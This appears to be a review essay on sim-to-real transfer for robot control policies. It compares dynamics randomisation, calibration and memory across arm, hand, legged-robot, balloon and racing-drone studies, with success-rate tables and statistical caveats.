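In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies for a robot arm that pushes a puck to a random target on a table. For each simulated episode, they drew new values for most of 95 parameters from wide ranges. The mass of each arm segment varied from a quarter to four times its default, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. The puck's mass varied from 0.1 to 0.4 kilograms (the real puck weighed about 0.2). They also added sensor noise and varied the time between actions. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same commands.

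The value estimator received the true parameters, but the policies did not. A trial succeeded if the puck ended within 7 centimetres of the target. In the table, the counts of successes on the physical robot were calculated from the published rates, and the last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval based on those counts.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Successes on the robot | Rate | Interval |
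|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, recurrent memory | 91% | 25 of 28 | 89% | 73–96% |
| Randomised, last 8 states and actions | 87% | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| Randomised, current observation only | 83% | 8 of 12 | 67% | 39–86% |
| Not randomised, current observation only | 51% | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of randomisation on memoryless policies. If the two policies were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 500 comparisons. The study didn't test a policy with memory trained without randomisation, so it can't show whether such a policy would also have failed.

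Peng and colleagues then trained further recurrent policies, each with one source of variation removed:

| Removed from training | Successes on the robot | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 of 28 | 89% | 73–96% |
| Variation in the arm's masses | 14 of 22 | 64% | 43–80% |
| Variation in the puck's friction | 13 of 27 | 48% | 31–66% |
| Variation in the time between actions | 5 of 17 | 29% | 13–53% |
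| Sensor noise | 3 of 12 | 25% | 9–53% |

The two largest drops came from removing things that change at every step, not from fixing a hidden variable such as mass. Some of the benefit usually credited to varying the physics may therefore come from training with imperfect sensors and irregular timing.

OpenAI's work on a five-fingered robot hand supports both kinds of variation. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) gave the hand the block-turning task that OpenAI later reused to test automatic domain randomisation. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long or reached 50 successes. They varied masses by up to 50 per cent either way, friction by 30 per cent and the block's dimensions by 5 per cent. Joint damping ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its calibrated value. They added a random amount with a spread of 0.4 metres per second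 squared to each of gravity's three components. They separately imitated effects missing from the simulator, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions, lost tracking markers and small random pushes on the block.

The researchers trained one policy for each arrangement and ran ten trials of each on the robot. They interleaved the trials so that wear on the hand would affect all the policies about equally. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the fully randomised policy did better, when each of its trials is compared with each trial of the other policy. Ties count as half.

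| Training | Mean successes | Median | Fully randomised policy did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomisation | 18.8 | 13 | – |
| No sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 | 54% |
| No variation in physics | 3.5 | 2 | 82% |
| No imitation of missing effects | 3.5 | 2 | 85% |
| None of these | 1.1 | 0 | 94% |

Training with sensor noise made little difference here because the motion-capture system was very accurate. When cameras located the block instead, leaving the noise out of training lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Reaching the same level of performance took about 100 years of simulated experience with randomisation and about 3 years without it. The hand-set ranges were mostly centred on calibrated values, so the results support adding variation to calibration, but not replacing calibration.

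### A robot that walked without it

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, reached a very different conclusion with a four-legged robot called Laikago. Their memoryless policies, trained in a simulator with fixed parameters, made the real robot walk without further training. The researchers measured the robustness of only one policy per gait on the hardware, for fear of damaging it. When trotting, the robot carried an extra 10 kilograms without falling, compared with an average of 9 in simulation. When pacing, it carried only 8, compared with 20 in simulation. With both gaits, it could climb only much gentler slopes than in simulation.

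An earlier project with the same robot had needed extra adaptation on the hardware. Xie and colleagues identified two design differences. Their policies received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their joint controllers were soft, which let the legs give way when a foot landed early. When they removed the velocity estimate or made the joints four times as stiff, the policies failed on the robot, even after training with masses that varied by 20 per cent, inertia by 50 per cent and delays of up to 20 milliseconds. Without the velocity estimate, the robot often fell sideways, and randomising its mass did not provide the missing information.

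In the design that worked, randomisation reduced the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot. But policies trained without randomisation failed when the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, while a policy trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated 32 milliseconds. The robot's own delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need the extra tolerance.

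These results are compatible with those from the arm and the hand. The manufacturer had measured the mass of Laikago's body to within about 5 per cent, and a policy that tolerated an extra 8 kilograms could easily handle an error of that size. The arm's simulator was poorly calibrated, and a hand turning a block makes and breaks contacts that are hard to model. Randomisation is useful when the simulator is wrong about something the policy is sensitive to, and Laikago's simulator apparently wasn't.

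### Memory and context estimates

The hardware evidence for memory is weaker than the evidence for randomisation. In the pushing study, memory raised the success rate from 67 to 89 per cent, but with so few trials, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six if the policies were equally good. On the robot hand, the recurrent policy averaged 18.8 successes, while two policies without memory averaged 4.7 and 4.6. However, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran those trials at different times, and repairs often changed the robot. The sharp fall in an older policy's score during OpenAI's Rubik's Cube project shows how much such changes can matter.

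There is better evidence that the hand's policy used its memory to infer the context. After five seconds of simulated handling, the memory's contents correctly predicted in 80 per cent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Memory helped only when conditions varied. In a simulator with no randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and reached the same performance.

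A more recent paper, *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tested policies that receive an explicit estimate of the context, computed from recent transitions. The experiment used a Franka arm to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target. In training, the box's mass varied from 0.1 to 1 kilogram, its friction with the table from 0.2 to 0.8 and its friction with the pushing tool from 0.1 to 0.5. In a harder version, the centre of mass also moved by up to 4 centimetres either way along the box. The paper compared three ways of training the estimator with plain randomisation, in which the policy had no estimate.

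They trained three policies per method and tested each in 60 real episodes, five for each combination of three table surfaces and four boxes. The table shows average success rates and the standard deviation across training runs.

| How the estimator learned | Centred mass | Off-centre mass |
|---|---|---|
| No estimator | 69% ± 3 | 32% ± 8 |
| By matching the true parameters | 71% ± 13 | 33% ± 5 |
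| By predicting the next state | 78% ± 4 | 48% ± 7 |
| From the policy's own objective | 78% ± 10 | 31% ± 24 |

Predicting the next state gave the most dependable improvement. With the off-centre mass, it beat plain randomisation by 16 points, about two and a half times the standard error. This is suggestive, given only three training runs per method. The other two methods did no better than plain randomisation on that task, so the paper's claim that context estimates help in every setting is too strong. The best method also depended on the task. In simulated pendulum tests with varying gravity, length and mass, training on the policy's own objective gave the highest average return.

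As in the simulated tests of Rapid Motor Adaptation, the estimator's advantage could come from the estimate or from the recent history, because the plain policy received neither. A recurrent policy without a separate estimator might have done equally well, and Iannotta and colleagues recommend comparing the two in future work.

### The case for measuring and randomising narrowly

If an engineer can weigh the robot, training its policy to handle other weights may be wasteful. Chen, Yu and colleagues tested this on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy…* (2024). They measured four parameters and trained one policy at the measured values, then trained others with one parameter either randomised or set 30 per cent too high. The table gives the drone's average horizontal distance from a figure-eight path, in centimetres, over three trials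 of ten laps.

| Parameter | Measured value | Randomised by 10% | Randomised by 30% | 30% too high | 30% too high, then randomised by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.6 | Failed | Failed |
| Inertia | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Motor response time | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Thrust coefficient | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

For every parameter, randomising around the measured value made tracking worse, and the wider range worsened it more than the narrow one. Randomisation rescued the policy trained with the wrong thrust coefficient but not the one trained with the wrong mass, although the true mass was probably inside the training range. A 30 per cent range around a value that is 30 per cent too high runs from 0.91 to 1.69 times the true value, so the true value is close to the lower edge.

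The difference between mass and thrust may partly reflect the direction of the error. Too high a mass makes the simulated drone sluggish, while too high a thrust coefficient makes it too responsive. Chen, Yu and colleagues tested only values that were too high, so a mass that was too low might have been less harmful. They also flew only one policy per arrangement, chosen at random from three training runs. The small spreads they report, mostly a few millimetres, therefore measure variation between repeated flights of the same policy, not between training runs.

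Xu and Tran (2026) report a more dramatic case in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*. The task was to swing a real pendulum upright by moving the cart it hangs from. They trained controllers with different amounts of randomisation, usually widening the ranges gradually, and tested them in simulation and then in the laboratory. The simulated results below come from the noisiest test and, where randomisation was used, from the controllers trained with gradual widening.

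| Randomised parameters | Range | Reached upright in simulation | On the real cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82 and 83 of 100 | Failed |
| All physical parameters | ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| Three motor parameters and hinge friction | ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| Three motor parameters | ±5% | 100 of 100 | Succeeded |

Xu and Tran conclude that average simulated reward is a poor guide to performance on hardware. In the noiseless test, the successful controller had a slightly lower average reward than most of the others. But in the noisiest test, it was the only controller that always got the pendulum upright, so a harder simulated test might have been a useful guide. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the range, because the successful controller differed from the others in both the width of the range and the number of parameters varied. Xu and Tran don't say how many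 hardware trials each controller had, and they describe the results as evidence from a limited campaign.

In the clearest comparison of measurement and randomisation, *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) used a second pendulum simulator in place of a real robot. They hid its mass of 2.0 and length of 1.5 from the engineer, whose initial guess was 1.0 for both. Without measurements, average returns were between −717 and −771 at every width of randomisation around the guess. Estimating the parameters from ten runs of random movements raised the return to −344, and using 50 runs raised it only to −337. With measurements available, training at the estimate alone always did best, and randomising by 50 per cent around it lowered the return by between 165 and 198 points.

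They also trained policies on the whole plausible range, from 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters. This range included the true values, but the average return was only −749. This may be partly because the range contained pendulums that the motor could barely control, and because 75,000 training steps were too few for so varied a task. The main limitation is that both simulators used the same equations and, apart from sensor noise, differed only in mass and length. A real machine also differs from its simulator in ways that no estimate of those two values can correct.

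### The case for randomising broadly

A measurement describes one machine at one time, so it doesn't account for a payload that changes between flights or for tomorrow's wind. Some quantities are also hard to measure at all. Offline domain randomisation helps only partly, because it relies on a log of past conditions. The arm that pushed a puck after training in a poorly calibrated simulator supports training over broad ranges. The most ambitious example of this approach is a drone policy called RAPTOR.

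Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, drew 1,000 simulated quadrotors from a distribution meant to cover almost all realistic designs. Mass, arm length, thrust, inertia and motor delay all varied, and a random outside force stood in for disturbances such as wind. Training had two stages:

1. Reinforcement learning produced a separate specialist policy for each quadrotor.
2. A single recurrent policy learned to imitate all the specialists. It did not receive the quadrotor's parameters or the outside force, so it had to work out what it was flying from its observations and past actions.

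The final policy has only 2,084 parameters and runs on the smallest drones' own processors. Eschmann and colleagues flew it on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On a figure-eight path lasting 5.5 seconds, its root-mean-square error ranged from 17 to 29 centimetres and averaged 20. On the Crazyflie, it was slightly less accurate than an earlier policy trained specifically for that drone, with an error of 19 centimetres compared with 17, or 19 compared with 15 if height is ignored.

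The 2.8-centimetre error that Chen, Yu and colleagues achieved on a Crazyflie is not fairly comparable with RAPTOR's, because their policy received the next ten points of the path and could turn in advance, whereas RAPTOR received none. They also used a different measure of error.

The policy's memory contains information about the drone. A linear formula applied to that memory predicted the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio in new simulated episodes, explaining about 95 per cent of the variation. Eschmann and colleagues argue that a memoryless policy trained on the same variety of drones would have to fly every drone cautiously enough for the weakest one, but they did not train one for comparison.

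They also flew one of the larger drones outdoors, in wind of about 7 metres per second with gusts of up to 10. It reached 10 metres per second over the ground with no sign of instability. Indoors, drones recovered from a strong fan and from blows with a tool, one of which tilted the drone by more than 90 degrees. A drone also flew with a mixture of two-blade and three-blade propellers, although every training drone had four identical propellers. The outdoor model could still hover with 1.2 kilograms of water bottles attached, slightly more than its specified limit. These were demonstrations, with no count of attempts and no second policy flown in the same wind for comparison. They show that the policy can handle such disturbances, but not how much of that ability came from the broad training distribution.

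In a second simulator, a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, above the training maximum of 5, stayed stable but flew at the wrong height. When Eschmann and colleagues capped its thrust to reduce the ratio to 5, it tracked the path very well.

### Why the two cases disagree

The studies in which narrow ranges worked better mostly tested a policy on one well-measured machine in one laboratory. They show how much broad training reduces performance when nothing unexpected happens. Their policies also had no memory, or at least no special means of inferring the context, so each had to use one compromise for the whole range. RAPTOR's recurrent policy could narrow down the context in flight. It also had to control drones so different that no single measured model would have served them all.

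So the best width for the training range probably depends on whether the policy can infer the context, but none of these experiments varies both. An experiment that did could train policies with and without memory on narrow and broad ranges, then fly all four kinds on the same drone, first in the condition in which it was measured and then with an unfamiliar payload or wind. If broad training barely reduces the accuracy of the policies with memory in the first test and helps them in the second, the argument for narrow ranges would apply mainly to policies without memory.

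For now, it makes sense to treat each parameter separately. The mass of a drone's frame is easy to measure and stays the same, so randomising it gains little. Payload and wind change from flight to flight, and friction between a finger and a block is hard to measure, so these are better candidates for randomisation. Although their results favour calibration, Chen, Yu and colleagues recommend randomising the thrust coefficient when it can't be measured accurately. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) cautions that a chosen range may still exclude the real machine's values, or be so broad that the policy becomes overcautious.

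### Differences that no parameter represents

Neither measurement nor randomisation can adjust a parameter that the simulator lacks. Tendons move the robot hand's fingers, but the simulator applied torque directly to the joints and treated all surfaces as rigid. On the real hand, the edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole. The hand also managed only a few rotations of a sphere, perhaps because the simulator modelled rolling incorrectly and never varied it.

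Crude substitutes can still help. The small random pushes, delays and motor slack in the hand's training did not reproduce any of these effects exactly, but training without them lowered the median from 13 successes to 2. They probably helped because many of the missing effects resemble a push or a delay in the policy's observations. In the pushing study, Peng and colleagues taped a packet of crisps under the puck, which made it slide more easily and gave it a soft, shifting base. The recurrent policy still succeeded 91 per cent of the time.

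Some of RAPTOR's drones bobbed up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They concluded that delays in the drones' software caused a large part of the sim-to-real gap, and that errors in physical parameters mattered much less. Future training could include the delay, but only because someone noticed the bobbing and found its cause.

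Sometimes it is better to change the machine's controls or improve the model. Xu and Tran's first swing-up controller flipped the motor voltage so violently that it broke a plastic wheel within two seconds. They added a filter to smooth the commands, both in training and on the real cart. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a 2018 project in which randomising the dynamics was not enough to get a legged robot to walk. It walked only after the researchers improved their model of its motors and randomised what remained uncertain.

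### How much a few trials can show

The hand study ran 10 trials of each policy on the robot, and the pushing study ran between 10 and 28. That is enough to distinguish a policy that never works from one that usually does, as in the pushing study, but not to detect smaller differences reliably. An experimenter needs about 62 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 70 and 90 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

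Two training runs of the same method can also produce very different policies, and running more trials of each policy does not solve this problem. In the Franka study's task with an off-centre mass, the method that trained the estimator on the policy's own objective produced the best policy, which succeeded in 63 per cent of its 60 episodes. But that method's three policies averaged 31 per cent, so the other two averaged about 15 per cent. If Iannotta and colleagues had trained one policy per method, as OpenAI did for its comparison on the hand, they could have ranked this method first or last depending on the run.

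## Systems used in the field

Robots in the field meet combinations of wind, mud and worn parts that nobody chose, whereas in a laboratory test an experimenter chooses the surface, the payload and the number of trials. A deployment tests the whole system, including the sensors, the safety rules and the repair crew, so success means that all of these together coped with real conditions. Measuring how much the training distribution contributed would require deploying a second policy, trained on a different distribution, in the same place, and hardly any team has done this.

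### Balloons in partly known winds

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. These balloons can rise and sink but have no sideways propulsion, so to stay near a point on the ground, a balloon has to find an altitude where the wind blows it back towards that point. Bellemare and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for this task that repeatedly chooses whether to rise, sink or stay at the same altitude.

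The policy has only partial information about the wind. Candido (2020) explains in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a balloon measures the wind only at its own position and in its wake, and that forecasts for other places are not always accurate. The wind also varies with place, altitude and time, so it has no single value for an episode, unlike the hidden context in most simulation experiments.

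The training winds came from a historical record of global winds with random noise added. In a commentary on the study, Osprey, in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, explains that the noise filled gaps in the data and covered more of the winds that could plausibly occur. Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, later presented an open simulator of the same task. It treats a wind field modelled on the historical record as the forecast, and adds a smooth random error to get the wind that moves the balloon:

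```
true wind (place, altitude, time)  =  forecast wind  +  smooth random error
```

The random errors in training give the policy practice with wrong forecasts. Without them, it would learn to follow forecasts without allowing for mistakes. Using a historical record also preserves the relationships between winds at different altitudes, which would be lost if each altitude's wind were drawn independently.

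During a flight, the system compares the forecast with the wind it measures, and uses the difference to correct the forecast at other altitudes. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also calculates how uncertain each corrected value is. With a single accurate measurement, the rule is

```
correction at another altitude   =  ρ · e

remaining uncertainty there      =  σ · √(1 − ρ²)
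```

where e is the forecast's error at the balloon, σ is the typical size of such errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors at the two altitudes. Suppose the forecast is 3 metres per second too high at the balloon, and typical errors are also 3 metres per second. At a nearby altitude with a correlation of 0.8, the system lowers the forecast by 2.4 and the remaining uncertainty is 1.8. At a distant altitude with a correlation of 0.2, it lowers the forecast by only 0.6 and the uncertainty is still 2.9.

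The policy receives these uncertainties along with the wind estimates, so it can learn when to choose a wind with low uncertainty over one with a better forecast. The network has no memory, but its inputs summarise past measurements, which makes the complete system history-dependent.

In July 2019, Loon tested a learned controller on a balloon over Peru. The controller had been trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. Loon's older controller, StationSeeker, which engineers had refined by hand for years, steered another balloon nearby. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout the test.

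A later version flew a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days, nearly 3,000 flight hours, trying to keep them within 50 kilometres of a fixed point. It kept them in range 79 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for StationSeeker, and used about 4 watts less power to change altitude. According to Candido, StationSeeker headed quickly for the target and often overshot it, while the learned controller mostly let its balloons drift inside the target area. Loon then put the new controller into routine service. Its technology chief told the technology journalist Dormehl that the controller was keeping balloons above users in Kenya. Loon closed in 2021.

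The Pacific test is unusually strong for field evidence because it compared two controllers in real winds for weeks. But StationSeeker, the hand-designed controller, differed from the learned one in almost every respect. Nobody flew a policy trained without the noise or without the uncertainty inputs, so the test did not isolate the effect of either.

Loon also chose a favourable location, where StationSeeker was already known to do very well. Osprey adds that suitably varied winds last only for months at a time near the equator, that disturbances from higher latitudes probably helped during the flights, and that the system might struggle elsewhere. Easy winds would have helped both controllers, so they explain the high percentages better than they explain the 7-point difference.

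A policy can beat StationSeeker and still be far from optimal. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) criticise balloon studies for comparing learned controllers only with simple hand-designed rules. They built a planner that needs no training. It predicts the balloon's path through the forecast winds, adjusts the planned altitude changes to bring that path closer to the target, and replans regularly. In the open simulator, with the same wind information, the planner kept balloons in range up to 24 per cent longer than Loon's learned controller, a gain of 1.8 hours a day. These figures imply the learned controller managed about 7.5 hours a day, or 31 per cent of the time, so the simulated winds were evidently much harder to handle than those over the Pacific. The planner needs more computation during the flight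 than Loon's controller, which does most of its computation in training.

### Legged robots on unfamiliar ground

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy trained for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy received readings from the joints and a motion sensor, but no camera images or laser scans. The shape of the ground, its friction and the forces on the feet were hidden from the policy. A teacher policy received them as privileged information during training, and the final policy learned to imitate the teacher using a history of sensor readings.

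The simulated terrain consisted of rigid hills, steps and stairs, and a curriculum adjusted their difficulty to the policy's ability. The real robot nevertheless walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water, conditions outside the training range that no simulator parameter represented. One possible reason is that the policy had often encountered a foot landing later than expected on uneven rock, which produces joint readings similar to those of a foot sinking into mud.

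Two of these robots took part in the 2020 urban round of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, in which robots search underground spaces without physical help from people. The policy controlled them through four one-hour missions without a locomotion failure. In outdoor tests on moss and mud, the new policy also walked considerably faster than an earlier controller. As with StationSeeker, the earlier controller was a different design, not the same policy with different training.

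Without vision, a robot has to bump into a step before it can react. In *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) therefore gave the policy a map of ground heights. Such maps are often wrong outdoors, because tall grass looks solid and deep snow hides the ground. During training, the researchers corrupted the map with errors ranging from slight noise, through large shifts in height, to noise so heavy that the map was useless. The policy's recurrent network had to infer from the legs' movement how much to rely on the map.

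The robot then completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike with 120 metres of climbing in 78 minutes. A hiking planner suggests 76 minutes for people. In the 2021 final of the same DARPA competition, four robots using this controller covered more than 1,700 metres without a fall, and their team won.

During training, Miki's and Bellemare's teams randomised both the physical conditions and the errors in the policy's inputs. Miki's policy had to infer whether its height map was reliable, and Bellemare's had to do the same with its wind forecast. Both systems worked in the field, but neither team fielded a policy trained on error-free inputs to see whether it would fail.

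### Drone racing from Swift to MonoRace

*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Swift estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors. The policy could not observe the errors in that estimate or the aerodynamic effects that the simulator lacked.

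Swift's developers fitted its training distribution to data. They flew an early policy in a hall with motion-capture cameras, recorded how the real flights differed from the simulated ones, and added models of these differences to the simulator. The model of position errors was random, so each simulated flight had different errors. They then continued training in the corrected simulator.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate and two from flying more slowly than the opponent. The races took place on an indoor track where the team had collected its data, so they were close to a laboratory test.

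The A2RL race in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025 came closer to field conditions. The organisers supplied the drones, chose the hall and banned external positioning systems, so no team could collect motion-capture data there. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology. The team randomised all the drone's physical parameters around nominal values during training. The policy is a small neural network without memory that turns the drone's estimated state directly into motor commands.

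The team trained several networks and named each after its fastest real-world time for two laps, so M16's best was between 16 and 17 seconds. The table shows how far some parameters varied in training, as a percentage above or below the nominal value.

| Parameter | M16 | M17 | M23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust coefficient | 15 | 40 | 50 |
| Drag coefficient | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Maximum motor speed | 15 | 33 | 40 |
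| Motor response time | 30 | 50 | 55 |

The fastest network was trained on the narrowest ranges in this table. The slowest, M23, was the most reliable, with 38 successes in 43 flights. This pattern matches the laboratory result on the Crazyflie, where wider ranges made a memoryless policy less accurate. But the networks also differed in their rewards and in the size of the gates used in training, so the ranges may not be the cause. M16 was also a retrained version of M17, so it had first been trained on wider ranges.

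During M16's fastest lap, the drone stayed stable even though forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the nominal model by more than 30 per cent. M16's training had varied thrust by only 15 per cent, so the lap may have gone well beyond its training range. Bahnam and colleagues credit the broad randomisation for this stability, but they had no network trained without randomisation for comparison.

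M17 won the time trial. In the knockout tournament, the team flew M17 in the first heat and M16 in the next two, and beat three human world champions. M16 also set the team's fastest time, 16.56 seconds. The published results list no finishing time for the human pilot in any of those three heats, and none for either side in the final. Two of the beaten pilots finished other heats in 19.71 and 20.74 seconds, both slower than M16's fastest time.

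The victory returned to the news in October 2026, when *Science Robotics* published the study. The team's own paper gives the April dates for the race, but DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, dates it to November 2025. The system used a map of the gates, so the track's layout was not hidden from it, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the drone had no preloaded map of the course.

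### Successes and crashes outside the training range

Members of the same laboratory then built a drone that has to infer more for itself. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, gave their policy a simplified image showing only the gates, together with rotation rates and motor speeds. They randomised the following in training:

| Quantity | Training range |
|---|---|
| Camera pitch | 45° to 55° |
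| Camera roll and yaw | 5° either way |
| Minimum and maximum motor speed | 20% either way |
| Thrust, drag and other physical parameters | 30% either way |
| Random acceleration along each axis | up to 3 m/s² either way |

SkyDreamer is based on Dreamer and shares its recurrent memory. In training, its world model also learns to estimate the true values of the drone's position, camera angles and physical parameters. In simulation, its estimates of thrust and maximum motor speed settled within about a second. Its estimates of drag never became more precise than the training range, apparently because drag had too little effect on the sensor readings.

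One test drained the battery until the drone's maximum motor speed fell below the training range. The maximum dropped from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second over five laps, whereas training had covered values from 2,480 to 3,720 and kept the value constant during each flight. The policy's estimate of the maximum speed followed the decline, and the drone changed its path and finished all five laps.

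In another test, on a larger track, five of six flights succeeded and the sixth ended in a crash. The drone that crashed had camera angles outside the training range, as measured before the flight, and Verraest and colleagues consider this the likely cause. The five successful flights all used one other drone, so a different fault in the drone that crashed is also possible. If the camera angles caused the crash, the contrast with the battery test makes sense, because the policy receives motor speeds directly but has to infer camera angles from images.

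MonoRace's crashes mostly had causes that its randomised parameters did not cover. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, which corrupted the drone's position estimate and caused both of M17's crashes in seven flights. The team fixed this by substituting accelerations calculated from a model of the drone whenever the sensor reached its limit, and the next three flights succeeded. In ten other flights, electrical interference from a bent camera cable spoiled between 8 and 75 per cent of the images, and two of those flights ended in crashes. In a race between four autonomous drones, MonoRace flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other aircraft.

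Simulation predicted MonoRace's completion times well but not its crash rates. Bahnam and colleagues attribute the mismatch in crash rates to vision errors that the simulator did not model accurately.

### Small numbers and unpublished failures

A short unbroken run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. SkyDreamer finished all 15 of its counted flights on small tracks, or 75 laps. If flights are independent, a system with a true crash rate of 18 per cent would still do this one time in twenty. For the four underground missions of Lee and colleagues, the corresponding failure rate is 53 per cent per mission. The SkyDreamer result also depends on how the tests were counted and set up. Verraest and colleagues left out one flight that they had aborted because the software failed to register a gate, and they covered part of the hall that the vision system kept mistaking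 for a gate.

Teams also publish successes more readily than failures. Suppose ten teams each field a policy with a 30 per cent chance of avoiding serious failure, and only successful teams publish. The chance that at least one success is published is then 97 per cent, and readers would not learn that most of the deployments failed.

Competitions reduce this problem, because organisers record every entry and a standard drone removes one difference between teams. In Abu Dhabi, the Delft drone reached 102 kilometres per hour. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival entry with separate planning and control modules, whose top speed in the time trial was 43 kilometres per hour. The two systems differed in vision, planning and control, so the speed gap cannot be attributed to randomised training. Two other autonomous teams,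 KAIST and Fly for Future, have no finishing time in their quarter-finals against human pilots.
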